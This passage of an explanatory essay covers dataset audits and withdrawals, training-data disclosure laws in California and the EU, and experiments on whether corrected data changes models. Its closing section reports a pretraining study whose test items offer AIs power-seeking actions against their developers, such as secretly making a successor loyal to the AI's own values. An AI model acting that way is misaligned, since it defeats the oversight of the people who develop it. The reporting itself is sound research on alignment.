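| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe, but hard to recognise from a picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Left after both tests | 158 | 133,697 |

The second test is rough, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, because imagining something differs from recognising it in a photograph. "Sister" scored 4.6, yet a picture of a woman doesn't show whether she has a sibling. Workers also gave low scores to words they didn't know. "Peasant" scored 3.36, and "cotter", a Scottish word for a kind of peasant, only 1.70.

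Crawford and Paglen's website ImageNet Roulette became popular in September 2019, the month their exhibition opened in Milan. Five days after the opening, ImageNet's team announced that it would remove 600,000 pictures. Ruiz (2019), in *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images*, linked the two events, and the artists said their project had "achieved its aims". But the team had already been working for a year and had submitted its paper in August. The exhibition may have influenced the timing of the announcement, but it can't explain why the work began. The announcement mentions the unequal error rates that *Gender Shades* had found in face recognition, so an audit of models may have helped prompt this audit of data.

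The team released the repaired version in March 2021, about eighteen months after the announcement. It had 1,043,587 fewer pictures, exactly the number that failed the two tests. ImageNet (2021) noted that the 1,000 competition categories, which most research uses, had not changed. Only three of those are categories of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, examined the repaired version. The surviving categories included "friend" and "stranger", which depend on who is looking, and both "professor" and "assistant professor", which overlap. All the pictures of rappers showed Black men. The dataset still contained 25,593 pictures from the deleted categories because they also belonged to other categories. Some pictures once labeled "lover", for example, now appeared only under "bosom". Crawford had already criticized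 the dataset before it was repaired, but anyone who downloads it can check these findings.

Luccioni and Crawford also object that the team never defined "safe" or said for whom the pictures should be safe. This is the regress objection in practice, since the students needed their own categories to judge ImageNet's. Even so, the audit removed hundreds of labels that hardly anyone would defend.

### 80 Million Tiny Images

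An outside audit preceded the withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and New York University had built the dataset by searching the web for nouns from WordNet, the dictionary behind ImageNet. It held 79.3 million pictures, each only 32 by 32 pixels. In *Large Datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) examined its labels and found many slurs. According to VentureBeat, nearly 2,000 pictures were labeled with one racist slur.

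The makers withdrew the dataset permanently at the end of June 2020, apologised and asked people to delete their copies. They explained that the pictures were too many and too small for anyone to be sure of finding every offensive one by eye. Science Foundation Ireland's *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020) credits Birhane's research with the withdrawal. The makers' statement supports this, since they gave the offensive labels and pictures as their reason.

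However, the audit might not have led to the withdrawal without press coverage. The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020) reports that MIT acted after a technology news site, The Register, alerted it. Prabhu and Birhane also say the withdrawal was a response to media coverage of their draft. The dataset had existed for more than a decade by then.

Neither this audit nor ImageNet's automatically led to changes in related datasets. The Chinese company Tencent also took categories from WordNet for its dataset, Tencent ML-Images. Prabhu and Birhane found that it still had at least 315 of the 1,593 categories that ImageNet's team had rejected, including "bad person" and "orphan". CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two small datasets that researchers often use to test image classifiers, came from Tiny Images.

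### MS-Celeb-1M

Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M in 2016 to help researchers develop face recognition. It contained about 10 million pictures of nearly 100,000 people, collected from the web. Harvey's *Microsoft Celeb* (2021), part of an investigation of face datasets, shows that the "celebrities" included 798 journalists, along with academics and activists. Microsoft also published a list of a million names, including Trevor Paglen's, so that researchers could search for more faces.

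Harvey's audit focused more on where the data came from and how it was used than on its categories. He traced the dataset's use through more than 100 research papers, including work by a Chinese military university and by SenseTime, a company that had supplied surveillance technology to the Chinese authorities. The *Financial Times* reported his findings on 10 April 2019, and Microsoft took the dataset's website down the same month.

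Microsoft gave other reasons, telling reporters that the research competition was over and that the employee who ran the site had left, according to Roberts (2019), in *Microsoft Removes Face Recognition Photos Amid Privacy Controversy*. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, nevertheless treat the removal as a response to criticism. They point out that it came within days of a second critical report, and that the end of a competition is not a common reason to remove a dataset. The timing makes their explanation likely, but Microsoft never confirmed it.

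### LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of about 5.85 billion links to pictures on the web, with their captions, published by the German nonprofit LAION. Developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. On 19 December 2023, Thiel (2023) of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* finding 1,008 links to known or likely pictures of child sexual abuse in the dataset. LAION took the dataset offline the same day.

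LAION gives the audit as its reason, but it also had a strong legal one. In its notice, LAION (2023) said it had spoken to Hamburg's data protection commissioner and that European law required the immediate deletion of such data. LAION had tried to filter out illegal material before publishing the list. According to a report by the news site 404 Media, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, public chat messages show that its leaders knew some might have got through. The audit identified specific links that LAION could delete.

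LAION (2024) released a repaired version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. Child-protection organisations and Thiel had supplied lists of hashes, short codes that identify a file without showing its contents, so nobody at LAION had to open the pictures. LAION compared more than 16 million hashes with its own records and removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from Thiel's report. Most of the other links had probably stopped working. A broader filter for suspicious content removed about 65 million entries from one version and 176 million from a stricter one.

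How auditors report a fault can affect how quickly someone fixes it. LAION complained that it first heard about the findings from a Bloomberg journalist, one day before publication, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. LAION also argued that outsiders could find the fault only because the list was public. Prabhu and Birhane had made a related point about JFT-300M, a Google collection of more than 300 million pictures that outsiders could not inspect. If audits reach only public datasets, developers who fear embarrassment have a reason to keep theirs private.

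The repair did not affect models that developers had already trained. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel praised LAION's work but wanted companies to withdraw "tainted models" next. Runway removed an older version of Stable Diffusion the same week, eight months after the audit. In Fortune (2023), Thiel blamed competition between companies for rushing many generative AI projects to market.

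### What happened to the withdrawn data

Withdrawing a dataset stops its makers from distributing it but doesn't delete other people's copies. MS-Celeb-1M reappeared on a file-sharing site in June 2019. That October, a face-recognition competition offered entrants 25 gigabytes of faces from the dataset. Harvey also found a November 2019 paper by Microsoft's own researchers, who had used the dataset and published a smaller version of it online.

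Peng and colleagues measured this continued use for MS-Celeb-1M, Labeled Faces in the Wild and DukeMTMC, a dataset for tracking people across several cameras. Researchers at Duke University had also withdrawn DukeMTMC in April 2019. The team examined a sample of 946 papers that cited any of the three datasets or their derivatives, meaning datasets and models made from them.

| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
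|---|---|---|
| Papers that cite it or its derivatives | 1,404 | 1,393 |
| Papers in the sample | 276 | 275 |
| Uses in sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |
| Derived datasets still online with the original pictures | 5 | 2 |

If the samples were typical, researchers used MS-Celeb-1M about 275 times in papers published in 2020, and DukeMTMC about 370 times. Some of these papers may describe work from before the withdrawals, but Peng and colleagues probably missed some uses because they had no complete list of derivatives. They also looked mainly at published research, which may reveal little about commercial products.

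Most continued use was through derivatives, which can lose the original terms of use. Microsoft's licence allowed only non-commercial research and disappeared with the website. Of 21 online code repositories with models trained on the dataset, only three repeated the restriction, while the other 18 offered the models under licences that allowed commercial use.

A derivative can also add new categories. Peng and colleagues identified 41 derivatives of the three datasets, and seven of them added labels, four for gender and three for race or ethnicity. Harvey gives another example, Racial Faces in the Wild, which used pictures from MS-Celeb-1M that Microsoft had collected without asking the people in them. Its makers ran the pictures through Face++ software and used the scores to sort people into Caucasian, Asian, Indian and African.

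Labeled Faces in the Wild stayed online, but in 2019 its creators added a warning that nobody should use the dataset to decide whether software was fit for sale. Companies were already using it that way. Of the 49 results added to its website after 2016, 41 were for commercial systems. The warning has no legal force, and Peng and colleagues still found four commercial systems whose sellers advertised their scores on the dataset.

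Few developers switched to the repaired version of ImageNet. Luccioni and Crawford looked at 65 models in a popular online library, all trained on some version of the full ImageNet. Only one used the repaired version. Another 24 used the 2011 version, which ImageNet's website no longer offers, and 38 used versions that Google or Microsoft had made for themselves. Microsoft's still had the categories deleted in the repair.

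Many of these models were older than the repair, but 20 came after it, and one of those had switched to the repaired data. That is weaker evidence than 1 in 20 suggests, because the 20 models belong to five families, and developers often train a whole family on the same data. Counted by family, one in five had switched. Developers may have kept the old data to compare their results with earlier ones. Nobody knows how many commercial systems use the old data.

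There is even less evidence of who switched to Re-LAION-5B. Hugging Face lists models trained on one part of it, but some of those models were last updated in October 2023, ten months before the repaired dataset came out, so they must have used the earlier data.

Peng and colleagues recommend that makers say clearly when and why they withdraw a dataset, and keep its licence and documentation online. The makers of Tiny Images had at least told people plainly to stop using it, whereas Microsoft had only taken down a website. Conferences could also ask researchers to check whether the data they used has been withdrawn. That would be hard now, because none of the 38 datasets Peng and colleagues checked had a stable identifier, and five had no name.

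### Engineers who write and read datasheets

Documentation could prevent some of these faults if it made engineers think before they used or released a dataset. Karen Boyd tested part of this idea in a 2021 experiment that gave engineers a datasheet. According to the paper's title, datasheets "help ML engineers notice and understand ethical issues in training data" (cited in Reid and Williams, *Right the docs*, 2023). But an engineer who notices a problem in an experiment may not be willing or able to delay a real product over one.

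In 2022, Amy Heger and colleagues reported interviews with 14 practitioners at one large technology company, who answered questions from *Datasheets for Datasets* about their own data. The practitioners didn't connect the questions with the ethical concerns behind them, and they wanted to automate as much of the work as possible, which Gebru and colleagues had advised against. Fourteen people at one company cannot represent the industry, but their answers suggest that filling in a form does not by itself make people think about who might be harmed.

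People who use other teams' data want better documentation. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites interviews with 45 practitioners from 28 organisations, who named documentation as one of their biggest difficulties in deploying AI systems. They found the documentation of public datasets "never sufficient" to understand the data. But the people who would benefit from documentation often aren't the ones who write it. Gebru and colleagues accept that datasheets create extra work for a dataset's makers, but hope that careful teams will gain a better reputation.

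### How fully people document their datasets

Hugging Face invites anyone who uploads a dataset to fill in a dataset card, a web page with suggested sections on topics such as the dataset's contents and limits. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Xinyu Yang, 2024) analysed all 7,433 cards on the site. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had a card with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded.

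Someone who picks a popular dataset will therefore probably find a complete card. The figures don't show whether good documentation attracts users, or whether teams with popular datasets have more time and reason to write it. They also measure only whether a section contains anything, which is a low standard.

Dataset cards also tend to say little about what people should consider before using the data. Xinyu Yang found that the section on this made up the smallest share of the content.

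More recent surveys have found similar gaps. *TEDI* (2025) turned ethical concerns about datasets into 143 questions whose answers others can check, and applied them to the documentation of more than 100 datasets that combine, for example, pictures and text. It concludes that many widely used datasets "do not meet minimum ethical standards", and that those standards are hard to meet at very large scale. Because it relied on documentation, a team that asked for people's consent but never recorded it could look worse than it was.

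Model documentation is uneven too. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards, the documents that describe trained models, on Hugging Face. More than 90% covered the model's design, test results and computing needs, but only about 60% mentioned unsuitable uses. Developers seem more willing to describe what helps other engineers run a model than what might discourage them from using it.

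A dataset can be documented even if it has no dataset card. The part of Re-LAION-5B on Hugging Face was downloaded 4,269 times in one month, and its page displayed "No dataset card yet". But LAION had published a long account of the repair on its website, with the date and result of each check. A survey of cards would miss that account, and so might someone who downloaded the data without visiting LAION's site.

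## What disclosure laws in California and the European Union have produced

Because voluntary documentation is uneven, California and the European Union (EU) have made some of it compulsory. Both require developers to publish a summary of their training data, but neither requires them to publish the data itself or undergo an independent audit. California's law applies to generative AI, which produces text, pictures or other content, and the EU's applies to general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. A shop camera that only sorts faces into male and female would probably fall outside both laws, as would most of the face classifiers that Crawford and Paglen criticise.

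### California's twelve items

California enacted Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) in September 2024, and developers have had to comply since 1 January 2026. The main requirements are in section 3111 of the Civil Code. Anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, even for free, must post a "high-level summary" of its training data on their website, covering at least twelve items. The law applies to systems released since the start of 2022, with exceptions for some used in security, aviation and defence.

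| Item | What the developer must describe | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The sources or owners of the datasets | Sources |
| 2 | How the datasets serve the system's purpose | Aims |
| 3 | The number of data points, which may be a range | Size |
| 4 | The types of data points or, for labelled data, the types of labels | Categories |
| 5 | Whether the data include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material | Legal status |
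| 6 | Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | Terms of use |
| 7 | Whether they include personal information | Privacy |
| 8 | Whether they include aggregate consumer information | Privacy |
| 9 | Whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why | Filters |
| 10 | When the data were collected, and whether collection continues | Age |
| 11 | When the developer first used the datasets | Age |
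| 12 | Whether the developer used synthetic data, which AI generates | Sources |

Item 4 is the only field in either law that directly covers labels, but the phrase "types of labels" is so loose that a developer could probably answer "gender" without listing the genders. Item 9 covers the purpose of any cleaning, and a developer could write "to improve quality" without saying what counted as good.

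*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this vagueness partly to lobbying. An early draft of the bill required "a description" of the datasets. After industry groups objected that the bill threatened trade secrets and used unclear terms, legislators changed this to "a high-level summary", allowed ranges instead of exact counts, and limited the law to generative AI. The California Labor Federation had supported the bill because employers might use AI to hire and evaluate workers, but the final law may not cover a program that only scores job applicants.

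### The European template

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train them. Developers have to fill in a standard form, the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

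While preparing the form, the AI Office (2025) said that developers should "disclose the ingredients but not the secret recipe".

| Part of the form | What the developer must give | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| General information | The model's name; the kinds of content, languages and latest date of the data; its size, in one of three ranges | The exact size and mixture |
| Public datasets | The name of each large dataset and a link to it; the general approach to selecting parts of it | The names of smaller datasets |
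| Private datasets | Whether the developer licensed data from rights holders, and of what kind; other private datasets | The licensors' names; the names of other datasets that are not publicly known |
| Scraped data | The crawlers' names and behaviour; the period and types of site; the top 10% of domains by amount of content | Individual pages and works |
| User data | Whether the developer trained on users' data, and from which services | What users wrote |
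| Synthetic data | The models that generated it | The generated text |
| Other sources | A description in words, including of data that people labelled for the developer | The labels themselves |
| Copyright | How the developer respects requests not to use material for training | Checks on particular works |
| Illegal content | A general description of how the developer avoids or removes it | Details of the filters |

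The form reveals more about sources than California's law does, but it has large gaps. Developers must name a public dataset only if it is large, meaning that it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind, such as text. They never have to name more than 33 datasets of one kind. Wikipedia, for example, made up far too little of *Olmo 3*'s training text to count as large. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a developer who uses it must name it but need not list the websites in it. The form's middle size range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a ten-thousandfold difference.

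The form also requires little detail about filters. Its section on illegal content explicitly excludes choices made to improve a model's abilities, and the Commission says it wanted to protect "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". Suppose a developer starts with Common Crawl, keeps the tenth of its pages that most resemble textbooks, and trains on the science pages three times. The developer would have to name Common Crawl, but could probably describe its method as "filtering for quality". It would not have to disclose that it chose pages for their resemblance to textbooks or that it repeated the science pages.

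### What companies published in California

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted documents under the California law. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* gives one list for all the company's systems: "publicly available data, data that we partner with third parties to access", information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI also says it began collecting data around 2018, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). An illustrator could learn from these disclosures that OpenAI uses public material, but not whether it used a particular drawing.

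Google published one short statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. In it, Google says the datasets "may include" copyrighted material and that some contain personal information. Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's document the most detailed of the three, with some information on how the company acquires and processes data. They judged none of them specific enough to protect anyone's privacy or copyright.

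A disclosure that answers each item by number is not necessarily more informative. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) follows the law's headings, but its entry on the purpose of its datasets describes the company's mission to "unite emotional intelligence (EQ) and raw intelligence (IQ)", which would be equally true of many different datasets.

### Grades for the European summaries

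At first the largest developers published nothing on the European form. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that they had found no summaries from leading developers such as OpenAI, Google and xAI, although the duty had applied for seven months. They graded five summaries, mostly from open-source developers, using a method they developed from standards for software quality management. Only Microsoft's summary, for its Phi model, failed. The Swiss AI Initiative received straight As for its model Apertus.

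That changed as enforcement approached. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is marked as the first version and dated 30 July, three days before the AI Office could start imposing fines. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, counted again the following week. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that AIAL had found 39 summaries and assessed 38 of them, and that it thought 20 models without a summary should have had one.

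AIAL gives each summary one grade for transparency and another for usefulness, based on the text of the AI Act and the Commission's notice. The two grades can differ because a summary can contain a lot of information that nobody can act on. In August, most summaries scored about C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness.

By early December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and 46 models that seemed to have no summary. The table shows the grades for some developers.

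| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| Microsoft | 8 | D to C+ | F to C |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ |

Eleven of the 64 summaries scored B+ or better for usefulness, and none of those came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or Microsoft. Another 27 scored D+ or worse.

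The grades are one team's judgement and have no legal force, but anyone can check many of the faults behind them. In August, AIAL found that no developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the form asks for the top domains. Most said they used Common Crawl without saying which version, so readers could not look up which pages it held. Mistral had not named its crawlers, and website owners need those names to block them. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did.

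Some summaries were also hard to find or match to a model. OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act. It had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and AIAL could not tell whether Sol needed its own. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) applies to that model and "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". The Commission allows one summary to cover several versions only if its content would be identical for each, and requires updates when new training data make a material difference.

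Blankvoort and colleagues argue that if small teams can write good summaries, rich companies can too. The small teams' summaries show that the form is workable, but disclosure is riskier for some developers than for others. A developer that trains mainly on public datasets gives away little by naming them, whereas a company that scrapes the web may help its competitors or invite a copyright suit by listing its sources.

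### xAI's challenge to the California law

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It has since changed its name to SpaceXAI. Its suit makes three arguments.

**Trade secrets.** The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property without just compensation. xAI says its datasets are private property, "valuable precisely because they are not public", in a complaint quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law (1)* (2025). On appeal, xAI also argued that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect.

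In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) thinks the law's reach back to 2022 may help xAI, because it covers models that companies built before they knew they would have to disclose anything. But xAI would also need to show that the law forces it to reveal real secrets, and OpenAI and Anthropic had complied with general descriptions. This is a strong reply to xAI, but it is awkward for supporters of disclosure, because accepting vague summaries would make the law less useful to readers as well as easier to defend in court.

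Another argument is that the law is too vague. It does not define "high-level", and the twelve items it lists are only a minimum. By January 2026 the state's Attorney General had issued no guidance, so a company cannot be sure when it has disclosed enough. This argument is hard to reconcile with the first, because a law too unclear to follow does not clearly require companies to disclose secrets.

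xAI says the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and asks for strict scrutiny. Under that test, California would have to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and closely fits it. Courts are more lenient when a law only requires a business to disclose "purely factual and non-controversial information". xAI suggests that legislators were partly concerned about bias in AI, which is a controversial subject. Sokhansanj answers that the law does not require anyone to report on bias.

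Even if every taxonomy is political, that doesn't necessarily help xAI here, because a description of a dataset's categories can still be factual. For example, a company can state as fact that its dataset labels people "male" or "female", even if people dispute whether those should be the only labels.

In early March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law (1)* (2026) quotes him criticizing xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals". He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied an intermediate test, which is easier for the state to meet than strict scrutiny.

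xAI appealed. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), it argued that the state had offered no interest beyond "consumer curiosity", which Bernal had acknowledged was not enough. California replied that the information helps people compare systems and work out where their biases or limits might come from. That is a better reason than curiosity, but the summaries published so far give people little to compare.

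The Knight First Amendment Institute supported California in a brief on 22 July. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that require companies to disclose accurate information about commercial products, and that California's law does not seem to burden xAI unduly. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could also threaten AI laws in New York and Illinois.

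The appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Popular AI reported that the court had published no decision by 28 November. The law remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend it for xAI, so a ruling would not settle whether the law is constitutional.

### Gaps in specification, enforcement and impact

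Shen and colleagues identify three ways a disclosure law can fail. It may require the wrong information (a specification gap), not make companies provide it truthfully (an enforcement gap), or produce information that doesn't change what anyone does (an impact gap).

The specification gap has the clearest evidence because it appears in the texts of the laws. Neither law requires companies to tell a novelist whether they trained a model on a particular book. The Commission only recommends that companies tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a given website. An auditor needs a random sample or the whole dataset to measure how well it represents different groups. Someone who wants to dispute a quality filter needs its definition of quality. More detail about sources would not provide that definition or address Orr's complaint that summaries omit the reasons behind a dataset.

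The evidence on enforcement is more mixed. In Europe, the prospect of fines seems to have led companies to publish at least something. In August AIAL could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but by December Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek had published theirs too. Some of the increase may reflect new models and a longer search. In California, large companies complied although the law names no agency to enforce it. The state would probably have to rely on its Unfair Competition Law, which carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

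Neither record shows that the summaries are accurate. Outsiders cannot find out by questioning a chatbot whether its developer paid for a dataset or obtained people's consent. Shen and colleagues compare the problem with food labels in the United States. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content, and it later stopped random sampling. Inspectors can at least test food in a laboratory. The AI Office can ask a company for corrections, but it does not plan to check whether particular works were in the training data.

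A developer who admits to using copyrighted books may face a lawsuit worth far more than California's penalty, so a vague answer can be safer. Shen and colleagues mention a similar problem with sesame labelling. After it became compulsory, more food companies listed sesame as an ingredient because over-reporting was less likely to bring a penalty. Google's statement that its data "may include" copyrighted material is similarly safe, and an author can learn very little from it.

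The impact gap is the hardest to judge. There is no good evidence yet that either law has led a developer to drop a source, change a filter or revise a category, but both laws are recent and nobody has measured this systematically. Shen and colleagues doubt that consumers will put much pressure on companies, since few people can interpret the summaries and most large models learn from similar web data. They place more hope in journalists, researchers and other intermediaries who can make the documents useful to the public.

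AIAL's grades are one example, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index is an earlier one. The Index compares developers, and its 2023 edition had ten indicators about data, including the data's size, composition and curation. Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman worked on both the Index and the paper on disclosure gaps, which says it is unclear what each indicator is meant to achieve. A company can raise its grade by describing its data more fully without changing the data. By contrast, *Gender Shades* published error rates, which the companies it named could lower only by improving their products.

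## Whether correcting the data changes the trained model

A developer could correct every fault that an auditor finds and still end up with much the same model. To find out whether a correction changes the model, researchers train one model on the original data and another on the corrected data, change nothing else, and give both the same tests. They often need a third model, because a correction that deletes data may change the model's behavior only by leaving less to learn from. If the correction deletes a quarter of the data, they train the third model on the original data minus a random quarter. Large models are expensive to train, so many experiments leave out the third model or train each model only once.

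### Blurred faces, balanced pictures and partisan text

Many of the pictures in ImageNet's competition categories show a person next to the object, such as someone walking a husky. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) used Amazon's face detector and online workers to find 562,626 faces in 17% of the pictures. They blurred the faces, trained several kinds of neural network on the blurred pictures, and compared these with networks trained on the originals.

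Blurring faces made a network 0.4 percentage points less likely, on average, to include the right category among its five best guesses. Covering each face with a grey box made it 0.7 points less likely. Networks trained on blurred pictures also did about as well as the others after further training for four new tasks, including describing faces. Developers can therefore give people in the background some privacy with little loss of accuracy, although height or clothing may still identify them. The experiment did not test whether blurring makes a model fairer.

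Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, did try to change a model's biases. They studied CLIP, a kind of model that learns which captions belong to which pictures, and trained more than 150 versions on a billion captioned pictures each. One bias they measured was a preference for one gender in pictures that give no evidence of anyone's gender:

preference = average of [p("man") − p("woman")]

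If the model gives a picture of a mountain a probability of 0.6 for "man" and 0.4 for "woman", that picture contributes 0.2. The other bias was an association between gender and occupation, such as between men and flying planes. To correct both, the team removed about 10% of the examples, so that men and women appeared equally often and no occupation appeared mainly with either.

Both biases fell. The general preference depended mostly on the data the model had seen last, so using balanced data for only the final tenth of training was an effective remedy. The association with jobs faded gradually the longer the model trained on balanced data, whether that data came first or last, so it is harder to correct if a developer discovers it late.

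Stereotypes can also return indirectly. Even when pilots are balanced by gender, a model can still link them with men, because cockpits look like machines and machines may appear with men elsewhere in the data. When the team also balanced related objects, such as computers and briefcases, the general preference fell further, but the link between gender and jobs became harder to remove. Balancing tended to make the model better at classifying pictures and worse at matching them with captions, though a newer design and better-filtered captions seemed to prevent the decline in matching.

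Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing the data is "insufficient for obtaining fair behavior downstream". Some of their tests used the male and female labels in UTKFace, so those tests could not show whether balancing helped people whom neither label fits.

In 2023, Shangbin Feng and colleagues gave existing language models further training on partisan news and social media posts, and the models' political leanings shifted toward the slant of the text. This shows that slanted text can change a model, but it does not show that removing such text from an ordinary corpus would reverse the change.

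Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) later examined the training data of open-source language models in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* Every dataset leaned left by their measure, and the political stances in the data correlated strongly with those of the models, in most cases even before post-training. This result shows where a developer might look for the cause of a slant, but it does not show that a more balanced corpus would remove it, because they did not retrain any model on a different mixture.

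### Removing text about AI or adding better examples

The web contains a great deal of writing about AI, from research on deceptive systems to novels about murderous computers. A language model that learns from this writing might imitate it when somebody tells the model that it is an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. The main four differed only in what they read about AI:

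- The **unfiltered** model read ordinary web text.
- For the **filtered** model, a list of words and names flagged 9.3% of the main training text as being about AI or about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000. The team replaced these pages with repeats of others, so that the amount of text stayed the same.
- A third model read ordinary text plus documents in which AIs **misbehave**, which made up about 1% of the total.
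- A fourth read ordinary text plus the same amount about AIs that **behave well**.

Other language models wrote the added documents, in the style of news articles, research papers, film summaries and so on. In many of the favourable ones, an AI considers a harmful action, rejects it and explains why.

The test had 4,174 questions, each offering one acceptable action and one "misaligned" action that would help an AI keep or gain power against its developers' wishes. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The team had added documents about situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, and used the other 1,503 to check whether anything the model learned from them also applied to other situations.

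The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on the first set of questions. The last three columns show the results after post-training, with different opening instructions.

| Training text | Before post-training | No opening instruction | "You are an AI assistant" | Told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
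| Filtered | 30.9% | 30.8% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Misbehaving AIs added | 50.8% | 26.9% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9.2% | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |
| Filtered, with well-behaved AIs added | 4.2% | 15.6% | 10.6% | 7.3% |

Before post-training, removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices by 14 percentage points, and adding favourable text reduced them by 36 points. On questions without matching documents, the rate of misaligned choices fell from 40% to 22% with filtering and to 6% with favourable text. Tice and colleagues suggest the filtered model's training data included hardly any examples of an AI facing a serious choice, so the model had no good example to follow.

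The filter removed nearly everything about AI, including reassuring pages, so this is not quite a test of removing harmful text. Guessing would give 50%, so the unfiltered model was not far from guessing, and the model trained on text about misbehaving AIs did no worse than guessing. How closely the training text resembles the test also seems to matter. When the team instead added fiction with kind AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, the model improved much less.

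With the favourable text, the average score across seven tests of knowledge and skill after post-training fell modestly, from 49% to 45%. The filtered model scored 48%. The team trained each model only once, at about $35,000 each, so small differences in either set of scores may be due to chance.

Developers can do more than delete pages and add new ones. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) mentions a project that also rewrote unsafe pages as safer stories and tagged harmful text so that developers could steer a model away from it.

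### Whether the effects survive post-training

People use a model only after post-training, which could erase the effect of its earlier training data. Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training, with about two million example conversations followed by about 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The advantage of filtering shrank from 14 points to between 4 and 10, depending on the opening instruction. The advantage of favourable text shrank from 36 points to between 22 and 29.

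The model that had read about misbehaving AIs ended up better than the unfiltered one, possibly because post-training can more easily suppress a behaviour that the model already represents clearly. But two other models, which read such documents only late in pretraining, ended up worse than the unfiltered one, at about 45% with no opening instruction. If these single runs are typical, deleting the bad examples could help or harm the finished model, depending on when it would have read them. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this.

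Their post-training was also simpler than that of the leading companies. It left out reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good results, and its safety examples mostly covered dangerous requests from users rather than AIs seeking power. OLMo 2, a model of about the same size trained without the added documents, chose the misaligned action only 7.7% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless. It differs from the experimental models in many ways, but its score suggests that developers can reach a similar result by other means.

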